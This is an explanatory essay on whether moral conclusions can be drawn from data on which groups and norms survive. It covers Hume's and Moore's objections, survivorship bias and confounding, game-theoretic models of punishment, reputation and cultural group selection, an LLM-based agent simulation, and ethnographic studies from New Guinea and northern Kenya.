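# Can morality be inferred from data about which social systems survive?

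## The question, and what survival data look like

Some villages, religious communities, firms and states last for centuries, while others break up within a few years. Groups also have norms, which are shared standards of behaviour that members uphold by disapproving of, or punishing, those who break them. Some norms spread across continents, while others disappear along with the people who kept them. Historians, anthropologists and economists have gathered records of what happened to these groups and norms. Whether anyone can learn right and wrong from those records is a question for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The question also involves cultural evolution, the process by which learned beliefs and practices become more or less common through copying, innovation and selection.

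The argument for a positive answer usually starts with trust and honesty. People who can rely on one another to behave well without being checked or forced spend less on guards, locks and lawsuits, and can take on work that nobody could manage alone. Such a group should survive famine, war and bad leadership better than a group of cheats. If so, a norm that has lasted a thousand years has passed a long test under real conditions, and the record of which norms lasted is evidence about how to live.

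Campbell's (1975) presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, made an unusually strong version of this proposal. He described moral traditions as recipes for living that hundreds of generations had tested and winnowed, and he suggested that on purely scientific grounds they might count as "better tested" than the best speculations of psychology and psychiatry. The mechanism he proposed was "blind variation and systematic selective retention". In his account, customs vary, often by accident. Conquest and imitation favour the customs of effective groups, and child-rearing and the pressure to conform pass those customs on. Nobody has to understand why a custom works for this to happen, so a tradition can contain knowledge that the people who hand it down lack.

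Campbell hedged this a good deal, calling his own address quasi-scientific speculation. He warned that selection produces wisdom about past worlds, and that a tradition keeps its worthless parts along with its valuable ones because the people transmitting it cannot tell them apart. He judged that modern weapons had made ethnocentric military patriotism obsolete, although he took it to be a universal product of social evolution. He asked only for a "grudging, skeptical respect" for tradition.

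Kuipers (2022) gives a recent version from computer science in *Trust and Cooperation*. He argues that ethics is an evolved body of cultural knowledge that encourages people to act in ways that promote their society's welfare and so their own. His argument is about welfare as well as survival, and a society can survive while its welfare is poor.

### Three claims

The proposal contains three claims. The correlational claim is that groups with a certain practice last longer than groups without it. The causal claim is that they last longer because of the practice. The moral claim is that the practice is therefore right, or at least that people have some reason to adopt it.

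Researchers can settle the correlational claim by counting, given good enough records. Suppose communes with daily prayer outlast communes without it. If the praying communes also owned better land, the causal claim may be false even though the correlation is real. If a garrison state outlasts its neighbours because it executes dissenters, both claims are true, but few people would infer that executing dissenters is right.

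### Why honesty needs support

Much of the causal claim's plausibility comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. In one version, two traders, Ann and Ben, exchange sealed goods that neither can inspect until both have gone home. Each can send good wares or rubbish. Sending good wares is cooperation, which means benefiting others at some loss or risk to oneself. The table gives Ann's profit first and Ben's second.

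| | Ben is honest | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben is honest, Ann earns 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If Ben cheats, she earns 1 by cheating and nothing by being honest. She earns more by cheating either way, and so does Ben, so both cheat and each earns 1, when both could have earned 3 by being honest. Mutual cheating, unlike mutual honesty, is an equilibrium, a pattern in which no individual gains by changing their behavior alone.

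Suppose neighbours shun anyone who cheats, and the shunning lowers the cheat's payoff by 3. Cheating an honest partner now yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from honesty. Cheating another cheat yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from being honest with a cheat. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other trader does, and mutual honesty is the new equilibrium. A pair of traders in the honest village makes 6 on each exchange, against 2 in a village of cheats, and the surplus can go towards granaries and walls. But somebody has to do the shunning, perhaps at a loss to themselves, and the same penalty would hold a useless norm in place so long as people gained less than 3 by breaking it. Formal models of cultural group selection (the spread of a practice because groups that have it outlast, absorb or are imitated by groups that lack it) have to account for both problems, which this arithmetic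 leaves out.

In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) set up the same conflict among 168 students in Valencia, who played for money in groups of four. In each round, every student received 50 units and chose how many to put into a group account. Each unit contributed paid half a unit to each of the four members, so it returned two units to the group but half a unit to the giver. Four full contributors end a round with 100 units each, and four who give nothing end with 50. A lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 125, while the others get 75. On the standard assumption that players maximise their own payoff, everyone should give nothing.

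In the plain game, students gave an average of 35% of their units over the first block of rounds. They gave 92% when the experimenters announced beforehand that the lowest-earning third of groups would have to stop playing after ten rounds. They gave 42% when the experimenters ranked the groups without removing any, and 36% when the lowest-earning individuals were removed rather than groups. Neither of these two results differed significantly from the plain game. Once the threat was gone, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% to 28% over the next ten rounds.

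The experiment is good evidence that a threat to the group can make people cooperate. It doesn't test whether cooperation makes real groups last, because the experimenters set rules under which contributions raised earnings and survival depended on earnings.

### How a practice persists

Outside the laboratory, a practice can last because members keep it, outsiders copy it, or groups with it outlast those without it. Each of these processes leaves different evidence.

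When members of a community simply keep a practice, the same rule appears in its court rolls or sermons generation after generation, without any group dying out or forming. Such a record is evidence that the practice is stable. It may be stable because it serves people well, or because anyone who abandons it suffers for it, as in the shunning example.

Copying produces a record of when each group adopted a rule. For example, a rule may appear in one town and then in its trading partners, while the same families go on living in all of them. Campbell thought that borrowing would favour useful customs if more prosperous groups were imitated more and if the borrowed customs had actually contributed to their prosperity. He granted that borrowers judge by apparent success and so may copy the wrong feature.

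To study which groups outlast others, a researcher needs a record of when groups were founded and ended, including those that failed. A group can end without its members dying. Conquerors often reorganise a defeated population under their own customs, so the losing practice disappears while most of the people live on. A map of where a norm exists today doesn't show how the norm spread. Forty villages with the same marriage rule might have copied it, or they might descend from one village that multiplied while its rivals failed.

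### Darwin, Spencer and Huxley

The idea that virtue helps groups win is older than any systematic data on it. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Darwin argued that if two tribes competed in the same country, "other circumstances being equal", a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would conquer the other. Selfish and contentious people, he wrote, "will not cohere". He expected this process to raise the standard of morality throughout the world.

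Darwin also saw that within a single tribe the bravest men die more often in battle and leave fewer children, so selection among individuals should reduce the qualities that make the tribe strong. He answered partly that people learn that helping others tends to bring help in return, but he gave more weight to their desire for praise and fear of blame. This second explanation is close to what later researchers call indirect reciprocity, in which reputation sustains cooperation. Darwin's list of virtues includes obedience and patriotism as well as sympathy, as one would expect of qualities that win wars. He called certain qualities moral on other grounds and then explained how they might spread; he did not argue that victory made them right.

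Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", connected the two subjects more closely. In his sociology, overcrowding leads to war, and war merges small societies into large "militant" ones under rigid command. Successful militant societies then turn to commerce and become "industrial". He held that industrial societies that better secure life, liberty and property must, other things being equal, prosper more and will gradually replace the others. He also wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less militant and more cooperative. *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), quotes that passage as an example of bad reasoning.

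The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had already replied to the whole school in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894). He accepted that moral feelings evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings did too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He also argued that "fittest" wrongly suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled far enough, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of struggle, because goodness demands self-restraint while the struggle rewards self-assertion.

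Huxley and Darwin seem to disagree on this last point, though they are largely talking about different kinds of competition. Self-restraint may well put a person at a disadvantage against other individuals while helping a tribe compete with other tribes. If so, Huxley's view that virtue is the opposite of what succeeds is too simple. His remark about the thief would still hold even if every virtue helped groups to last, because explaining how a tendency arose gives no reason to prefer it.

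The project came back in the twentieth century. In 1975, the year of Campbell's address, the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that the time had perhaps come for ethics to be "biologicized" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*).

### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

A causal claim about which groups survive does not by itself establish a moral claim. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, noticed that writers on morality move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be the case without explaining the step. He said they owe a reason for it, because "ought" expresses something new. For example, getting from "honest groups last longer" to "people ought to be honest" requires a further premise, such as "people ought to do what helps their group last". Data on which groups survived and which died out do not contain that premise.

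In his chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore tested claims that "good" just means some other thing, X, by asking whether things that are X are good. His example was "what we desire to desire": one can sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and the question is plainly about more than one's desires. The same test applies to survival. Someone who asks "this practice helps groups last, but is it good?" isn't confused, as someone who asked whether a triangle has three sides would be. Moore concluded that "good" names a simple property that no definition of this sort captures. He allowed that the things we desire to desire might happen always to be good, but argued that the two ideas would still differ.

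Moore accepted some uses of evolution in ethics. He thought one can hold, without fallacy, that evolution has on the whole been progress, or that "more evolved" is a reliable sign of "better". Both views need a prior judgement about what is better, which evolution cannot provide. One can also hold that evolution teaches us what is attainable and by what means. For Moore, the fallacy is to think that we ought to go in the direction of evolution simply because it is the direction of evolution.

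It is doubtful that Spencer thought this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* maintains that Moore misread him, and that Spencer was a utilitarian who believed that happiness is the ultimate end and that social evolution favours the rules that produce it. Moore conceded that Spencer's main view was something like this, and complained mostly that Spencer shifted between it and the cruder one. On the utilitarian reading, survival matters only as a sign of happiness, so the argument needs evidence that lasting societies are happy. Later philosophers who think moral facts are natural facts have replies to both Hume and Moore.

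### How a list of survivors misleads

The correlational claim can go wrong even before any philosophical question arises. In an invented example, 200 of a region's 250 villages have a rule that every household must store its grain in common, and the other 50 have no such rule. After fifty years, 20 villages with the rule and 10 without it remain.

A traveller who arrives at that point finds thirty villages, two thirds of which store grain in common. Only one in ten of the villages with this rule survived, against one in five of those without it. Most of the survivors have the rule because an even larger share of villages had it at the start. A traveller who sees only the survivors may well conclude that common storage keeps villages alive. This mistake, drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted without counting those that failed, is called survivorship bias, and anyone who studies only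 famous long-lived societies risks making it.

Counting the failures is still not enough. Suppose that the region has good land and poor land, and that the villages divide like this:

| | At the start | After fifty years | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good land, with rule | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Good land, without rule | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Poor land, with rule | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Poor land, without rule | 20 | 1 | 5% |

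The totals are the same as before, but on both good and poor land, villages with the rule have a survival rate a third higher than those without it. They looked worse overall because nine in ten of them were on poor land, where most villages fail. This is confounding, which occurs when another factor, here the soil, affects survival and is also correlated with the practice. Because the last row has only one survivor, chance could also account for part of the pattern. Darwin admitted that it is very difficult to judge why one tribe has succeeded and another has not, since progress seems to depend on many conditions at once. Eckel and colleagues give a similar reason for using the laboratory, which is that conflicts among modern societies are too complex for anyone to isolate the effect of cooperation.

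Reverse causation occurs when survival, or the prospect of it, produces the practice. An old and secure village can trust strangers at little risk, so its trust may be a result of its long life. Danger to a group can also produce a practice. The Valencia students gave more because their group might not continue.

Censoring affects any measure of durability, meaning how long a group or norm lasts. Thirty villages still existed when the record stopped, so an observer knows only that each lasted at least fifty years. The average will be too low if the observer leaves these villages out, since they lasted the longest, or treats year fifty as their end.

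Galton's problem, named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, is that societies that share ancestors or borrow from neighbours are not independent cases. If the 20 surviving villages with common storage all descend from one settlement, they count as closer to one case than to 20.

Campbell had a partial answer to this last difficulty. The religions of ancient China, India, Mesopotamia, Egypt, Mexico and Peru, which he took to have developed independently, all taught people to curb selfishness, greed and dishonesty. Agreement among separate traditions is better evidence than agreement among related ones. But all six religions belonged to civilisations that built cities, and nobody has counted how many societies taught the same restraint and failed before building any.

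## What formal models say about which norms survive

In a model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1992, punishment can keep cooperation common in a group, but it can also keep any other behaviour common, including behaviour that leaves every member worse off.

Suppose that following a norm lowers a member's payoff by 2, and that anyone who breaks it receives a punishment that lowers their payoff by 5. Suppose also that each member's payoff changes by 10 when the whole group follows the norm, and that one person's lapse doesn't noticeably affect this change.

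| | The norm gains each member 10 | The norm costs each member 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Member who complies | 10 − 2 = 8 | −10 − 2 = −12 |
| Lone member who breaks the norm | 10 − 5 = 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| Member of a group with no such norm | 0 | 0 |

A lone rule-breaker ends up 3 worse off than her neighbours in both columns. The 10 doesn't affect her choice, because she gains or loses it whatever she does. Both norms are therefore equilibria and either could last for centuries, although one leaves people 8 better off than they would be with no norm and the other leaves them 12 worse off. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can hold in place.

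### Who pays for the punishing

The table leaves out how punishing affects the punisher's own payoff. If punishing lowers it by 1, a member who obeys the norm but leaves the punishing to others ends up 1 better off than a member who punishes. If everyone leaves it to others, nobody punishes. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good, which people who cooperate but never punish can exploit.

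Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can make "anything" stable if punishers also punish members who fail to punish. A member who doesn't punish then loses 5 by being punished and saves only 1, so members keep punishing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls the punishment of non-punishers a questionable assumption about real people. It also points out that Boyd and Richerson had already found an equilibrium with substantial cooperation without assuming this. On this view, it was premature to conclude that punishment supports every norm equally well.

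The criticism weakens one way of reaching the result, but Henrich and Boyd proposed another, in which people tend to copy whatever most others do. When nearly everyone obeys a norm, punishers seldom have anyone to punish, so being willing to punish puts them at very little disadvantage, and a mild tendency to conform can outweigh it. Conformity supports harmful norms as well as useful ones, because people copy the majority whatever it does.

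### Competition between groups

If so many norms can be stable within a group, something besides stability must explain why cooperative ones are common. Boyd and Richerson propose cultural group selection, which acts on groups that have settled at different equilibria.

Biologists have long been suspicious of explanations that appeal to the good of the group, and the Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, shows why. Let *p* be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and let *w* be the number of successors a person leaves, whether children or imitators. Let *P* be a group's share of cooperators and *W* its average number of successors per member. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall share of cooperators, Δp, is given by:

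**average w × Δp = Cov(W, P) + average over groups of Cov(w, p)**

The covariance of *W* and *P* measures selection between groups, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more successors per member. The covariance of *w* and *p* inside a group measures selection within groups, and it is negative if cooperators leave fewer successors than the group's other members. The full equation has another term for changes during transmission. *Doing cultural evolution right* gives the example of people growing taller because nutrition improves.

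Suppose two groups are the same size, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each person's number of successors is 1 plus the share of cooperators in their group, and helping others reduces a cooperator's number by 0.2. Cooperators therefore leave 1.6 successors each in the first group and free riders leave 1.8, compared with 1.0 and 1.2 in the second. The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%, but rises overall from 50% to about 53% because the more cooperative group grows faster. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032.

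If people move between the groups until the shares of cooperators are 55% and 45%, the between-group term drops to 0.002, the within-group term becomes about −0.05, and overall cooperation falls below 47%. Such mixing is the usual objection to group selection. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* applies this objection to human genes, arguing that selfish individuals can enter an altruistic group and multiply there, and that people have migrated between groups too much for large genetic differences to last.

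*Transmission coupling mechanisms* (Boyd and Richerson 2010) defends selection among equilibria against this objection. When groups are at different equilibria, migrants have a reason to adopt the local behavior. If punishment takes 5 from an offender's payoff and obeying takes 2, a free rider who moves into a group that punishes does better by obeying. Someone who moves the other way does better by no longer obeying, because nobody punishes. Selection within each group therefore preserves the differences between groups, so competition between groups can still favor some norms over others. According to the paper, this process is unlikely to be an important force in genetic evolution. People can change a habit within weeks of arriving, whereas selection changes gene frequencies over generations, during which migrants keep coming.

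In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) modeled the harder case in which punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. Free riders have the same advantage over cooperators however common they are, but the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as free riders become rare. Weak selection between groups can then be enough to sustain punishment.

Selection between groups favours the norms that win the particular kind of competition taking place. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes competition through faster population growth, imitation by neighbours, and direct conflict such as war. Suppose the norm in the right-hand column of the table is a harsh military code that makes people miserable but strengthens their army. Conquest could spread it, while neighbours free to choose whom to copy might reject it. Like the Valencia experiment,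 a model in which the more cooperative group wins assumes that cooperation is an advantage, so it can't test that assumption. Fieldwork would have to establish whether real groups replace one another often enough for these effects to matter.

### Reputation and the leading eight

Indirect reciprocity needs no one to pay for a punishment, because people can simply refuse to help those with a bad reputation. Most models of it use the donation game, in which one player decides whether to pay a cost *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. A "moral system" in this literature combines a strategy, which determines whom a person helps, with a judging rule, which determines whom observers call good or bad. (Modellers call the judging rule a "social norm", a narrower use of the word than the ordinary one.)

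An early judging rule, Scoring, gives a good reputation to anyone who helps and a bad one to anyone who refuses. If Ann refuses to help a known cheat under this rule, she gets a bad reputation and the next person refuses to help her. People who don't discriminate between honest people and cheats can therefore do better than her, and the system can break down.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa paired 16 strategies with 256 rules for judging an actor by the deed and both people's reputations. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight kept cooperation high in the donation game and resisted every rival strategy. All of these "leading eight" excuse justified refusals, so a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing a good name. They differ over several other cases, including how to judge a good person who helps a bad one.

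### A million moral systems

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested a much larger set of systems in a wider range of games. They covered every symmetric two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow. Each would prefer that the other shovelled, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer only by working together, and each does best by doing what the other does.

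A strategy in the study specifies one of two actions for each combination of the two players' reputations. Each reputation is either good or bad, so there are four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 strategies. A judging rule assigns one of two verdicts to each combination of both reputations and both actions, so there are 16 combinations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Pairing every strategy with every rule gives 1,048,576 moral systems.

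Peña and colleagues calculated how often members of each population would cooperate once reputations had settled. They then calculated the share of possible payoffs for which no rare newcomer with a different strategy could do as well as the residents, averaged over the three classes of game. In the main analysis, attempts to cooperate failed 2% of the time, and observers assigned the wrong reputation 2% of the time.

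A cluster of 1,024 systems combined high cooperation with high stability, and a clear gap in stability separated them from all the others. Their strategies are discriminating, meaning that someone in good standing cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. The definition leaves open what a person in bad standing does with each kind of partner, so four strategies qualify. The systems' judging rules are "consistent", meaning that when a person's partner acts as the system prescribes, observers call her good if she also does what it prescribes and bad if she doesn't. This settles only eight of a rule's sixteen verdicts, so each strategy has 2⁸ = 256 consistent rules, for a total of 1,024 systems.

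Consistency helps because reputations have to direct cooperation towards people who follow the system. If observers give good reputations to newcomers with a different strategy at least as often as to residents, the newcomers receive at least as much help and can spread.

The 256 systems that held up best have a "contrite" strategy, in which people in bad standing cooperate with everyone to make amends. A snowdrift game with invented payoffs shows how contrition makes a difference. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector gets 6.

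In a population without contrition, two people in bad standing both defect. Each gets 0, regains good standing for having followed the rules, and earns 5 in the next round. A contrite newcomer in bad standing instead cooperates and gets 3, but observers disapprove. In the next round she cooperates with a partner in good standing, who defects against her, and she gets 3 again before regaining good standing. Her total is 6 against the residents' 5, so contrition can spread. In a contrite population, two people in bad standing both cooperate, and each earns 5 + 5 = 10 over the two rounds. A newcomer who defects gets 6, then loses the next partner's cooperation and gets 3. Her total is 9 against the residents' 10, so the contrite population resists invasion.

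Peña and colleagues also proved a general result for the case in which intended cooperation never fails and mistaken judgements become vanishingly rare. They started from 114,688 systems in which nearly everyone cooperates and has a good reputation. Of these, 12,800 resist people who always defect in every dilemma, and 4,608 also resist people who always cooperate. Only the 256 consistent, contrite systems, including one of the leading eight, resist every other strategy in every dilemma. All eight remain stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but six of them are inconsistent and fare worse in snowdrift games, stag hunts or both.

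### The price of stability

Even people who always cooperate cause trouble for a moral system, because they also help people in bad standing. In some stag hunts, they can spread through a population whose observers approve of such help. In the stable systems, observers prevent this by condemning anyone in good standing who cooperates with someone in bad standing.

Many moral views reject that verdict. Most accounts of medical ethics say a nurse does nothing wrong by treating a wounded thief, and Christianity tells people to love their enemies. Bad standing in the model can also be undeserved, because observers make mistakes, and anyone who helps a person misjudged in this way loses good standing too. The contrite systems let a person recover after one act of cooperation, but a real reputation may take years to repair. If the result is evidence about morality, it is equally strong evidence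 for making amends and against showing mercy to people in disgrace.

Consistency is also a less demanding moral standard than it sounds. Peña and colleagues call it a close cousin of the golden rule, since it asks people to judge others by the standard they keep themselves. But under one of the four discriminating strategies, people in bad standing defect against everyone, and observers following its consistent rules restore their good standing for doing so. Peña and colleagues compare this to an honour culture, in which people recover their standing through a show of hostility rather than an apology. These systems are stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts, but unstable in some prisoner's dilemmas.

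The theorem holds when everyone shares the same opinion of each person, that opinion is simply good or bad, and mistakes are rare. Real people disagree about one another, and earlier models suggest that cooperation tends to collapse when everyone judges privately. Peña and colleagues also assume that people use one moral system for all situations. If a whole society could recognise which game it was in and switch systems together, a set of three inconsistent systems would be just as stable. They also hold the judging rule fixed while strategies compete. Their result therefore shows which populations would keep behaving the same way if their judging rule stayed the same, but not whether a different rule would replace it.

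*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models competition between rules for judging other people's behavior. The model divides a population into two groups, each with its own shared opinions and possibly its own rule, and people can move to the group whose members earn more. Everyone plays the donation game and helps only those whom their own group considers good. Stern Judging competed best. Under this rule, observers approve of refusing to help a bad person and disapprove of helping one. A group that began as a minority could take over the whole population.

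For two groups of equal size, Kessinger and colleagues derived the condition under which group 1 grows:

**(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0**

Here g₁₁ is the share of group 1's members whom group 1 considers good, g₁₂ is the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, and so on. Suppose that *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Group 1 considers 90% of its own members and 45% of group 2's members good, while group 2 considers 95% of its own members and 60% of group 1's members good. The sum is 2 × (−0.05) + 4 × 0.15 = 0.5, so group 1 grows. Its members help one another less than group 2's members do, but they gain because outsiders help them more often than they help outsiders. A way of judging people can therefore spread partly because of this imbalance, which is a poor reason to grant it moral authority.

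### Moral feelings in place of rules

People act from sympathy, loyalty or a sense of fairness, and seldom follow a table of reputations. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) asked which such motives could evolve and persist. They took their list from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which holds that moral judgements draw on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

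Players in their model meet at random and play a game with two actions. The game's payoffs determine reproductive success, or fitness. A moral principle adds a private reward to some outcomes, so a player may choose an action that lowers her own fitness because it feels right, but selection depends only on fitness. A principle is stable if its holders have average fitness at least as high as anyone else's, even after a small number of people with some other principle arrive.

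The five principles reward different things:

- Care rewards whatever is best for the other player.
- Fairness rewards the more equal outcome.
- Authority rewards coming out ahead of the other player.
- Sanctity rewards the action that would be best if both players took it, whatever the other player does.
- Loyalty rewards helping a partner who takes that action and harming one who doesn't.

In the trading game from the previous section, care rewards Ann for honesty whether or not Ben is honest. If the reward outweighs every temptation to cheat, Ann is always honest, so a cheat earns 5 from each person like her, while such people earn 3 from one another. Fairness rewards Ann for being honest if Ben is honest and for cheating him if he is dishonest. Avataneo and colleagues found that fairness can be stable in every type of game, while care is stable only in some.

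They also found that the five principles are enough to produce every stable pattern of motives in these games, with negligible exceptions. Two different pairs of the principles can each produce all of the stable patterns on their own. Every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moral outlooks can coexist without evolution eliminating either. Earlier models of selection among individuals had usually predicted that everyone would hold the same kind of morality to the same degree.

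A stable principle doesn't necessarily make people better off, even if "better off" just means having higher average fitness. A stable moral code would need only fairness or loyalty to secure every possible improvement. Avataneo and colleagues also studied "moral overdrive", in which moral rewards completely outweigh fitness. Overdrive can be stable in some games, but it never raises average fitness above what people would get by playing for fitness alone.

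The trading game suggests why. In one example, Ann gets a fairness reward of 7 for being honest with an honest partner and 1 for cheating a cheat, and she meets someone who is honest 40% of the time. Counting these rewards, she expects 0.4 × (3 + 7) = 4 from staying honest and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (1 + 1) = 3.2 from cheating, so she stays honest. Her partner, who cheats her 60% of the time, earns an average of 4.2. That is more than the 3 that honest traders earn from one another, so people like her partner would multiply.

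These results depend heavily on the definitions. Avataneo and colleagues admit that defining authority as a liking for being ahead leaves out deference to superiors, and that some practices connected with sanctity may be cultural accidents that don't benefit the community. In the main model, people can see one another's motives. The results still hold when people see them imperfectly, but earlier work found that non-selfish motives do badly when nobody can see them and people meet at random. The model predicts that more market-oriented societies will show more sanctity and less care, and a comparison of countries in the World Values Survey supported both predictions.

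### Simulated societies

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used characters played by a large language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of equations. Eight hunter-gatherers gathered plants, hunted, shared food, robbed, fought and had children in a text-based world. Two would help anyone, two helped those who reciprocated, two cared only for kin, and two were selfish. Children inherited their parents' type. The type that would help anyone still had living members at the end of 12 of the 20 runs, compared with 10 for reciprocators, 8 for kin-helpers and 4 for the selfish.

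Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and their selfish characters did fare badly, partly because they attacked one another. But the 12 runs under harsher conditions included only four per condition, so the difference between three survivals and two means very little. The study's best-replicated result favours kin-helpers, who care only about their families. When food was plentiful and moral types were visible, they survived most often, in 6 of 8 runs, and they also did best in most runs with two other language models. The selfish characters' attacks on one another may also partly reflect the models' training on human writing, including fiction in which selfish characters often come to a bad end.

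One proposal in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would use experiments to choose moral codes as well as study them. AI agents with different goals would adopt rules about what each may do to pursue them. Designers would gradually adjust the rules, using an evolutionary algorithm or a similar method, to maximise the expected payoff to agents in the group. Ideally, the search would end in a stable code that people would recognise as good. But because only payoffs to agents in the group count, the search could find excellent rules for dealings among them and give no weight to a person or an animal with nothing to offer them.

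### Whose payoffs count

Given a set of payoffs, a model can show which patterns of behaviour could last. This can correct bad guesses, such as the idea that helping everyone is the safest way to keep a community cooperative. But in every model here, the modeller supplies the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben run the only two bakeries in a town and agree to keep the price of bread high. If we call keeping the agreement "honesty" and undercutting it "cheating", the table of profits can be the same as the one in the trading game. A judging rule that rewards loyal price-fixers and shuns those who undercut them would then be as stable as one that rewards honest traders. The townspeople who pay too much for bread are not in the table, and a modeller must decide that they matter before including them.

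## Ethnographic evidence on group competition and shared moral rules

When a local group in the New Guinea highlands broke up, most of its members were usually still alive. Fighting with neighbours would weaken the group over some years, and after a bad defeat its families would take refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected such cases to find out whether groups there replaced one another often enough for cultural group selection to matter.

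Soltis and colleagues drew on the reports of early ethnographers, researchers who live among a people and describe their way of life. Five reports contained enough detail to calculate the rate at which groups ended. Among the Mae Enga, 5 of 14 groups ended within fifty years, or about 18% per generation of 25 years. The lowest rate was about 8%, among the Maring. The highest estimate was 31%, for the Fore and their neighbours, but a different count of the groups lowers it to 10%. Soltis and colleagues calculated that, at rates like these, a practice that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others.

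A simplified calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose one group in twenty has a practice that prevents collapse. Groups without it keep collapsing at 18% a generation, and the surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to fill the empty places. The ratio of groups with the practice to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.22, each generation. At that rate, the practice takes 26 generations, about 650 years, to spread from 5% of groups to 90%. If the practice only halves the risk of collapse, it takes 49 generations, more than 1,200 years.

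The extinction rates measure how often groups ended, but not why. A group may have lost because it was small or its allies deserted it, even if its members were as honest with one another as the victors were. Extinction was also too slow for conquest to explain norms that change within a lifetime, although conquest could have influenced norms over the thousands of years since people began to farm.

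The expansion of the Nuer at the expense of the Dinka, in what is now South Sudan, offers better evidence about causes. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* attributes the Nuer's success to superior organisation in conflict. Some Dinka died, but many became Nuer themselves. The Nuer way of organising people spread because groups that had it beat groups that lacked it, but it gave them that advantage by helping them take other people's land and cattle.

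### Herders in northern Kenya

The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana keep livestock on overlapping land in northern Kenya, and most of them raid their neighbours. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) looked for traces of past selection among these groups. They reasoned that if cultural groups have long competed as units, people's norms should favour helping those who share their culture, and favour helping others less as cultural difference grows.

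Handley and Mathew sampled 793 people from nine clans, 759 of whom said whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. They used the answers to calculate cultural Fₛₜ, the share of the variation in a belief that lies between two groups rather than within them. Fₛₜ is 0.16 if 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large group agree with a statement, and 0.01 if the figures are 55% and 45%. Averaged over the 49 statements, Fₛₜ ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same ethnic group or between Turkana territorial sections, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four ethnic groups. Estimates of genetic Fₛₜ between neighbouring peoples are generally far lower, so these groups meet one of the conditions for selection between groups in the formal models.

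Participants then heard sixteen short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, and participants judged whether the character acted rightly. In the statistical model, raising Fₛₜ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would endorse cooperating. Differences in norms about raiding were the strongest predictor, and geographical distance had no significant effect of its own.

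That last result is less secure than it looks, because distance and cultural difference were strongly correlated (0.93). The measure of cultural difference was also coarse, because the study assigned the same Fₛₜ, the average over all six pairs of peoples, to everyone who heard about a stranger from an unspecified ethnic group. The main finding is therefore close to the simpler finding that people favour their own ethnic group, which has several possible explanations, including fear of the people who raid them.

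Contrary to the prediction, Rendille who were asked about a Samburu stranger endorsed cooperating with Samburu more often than with members of another Rendille clan, who were culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on Samburu friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm through discussion.

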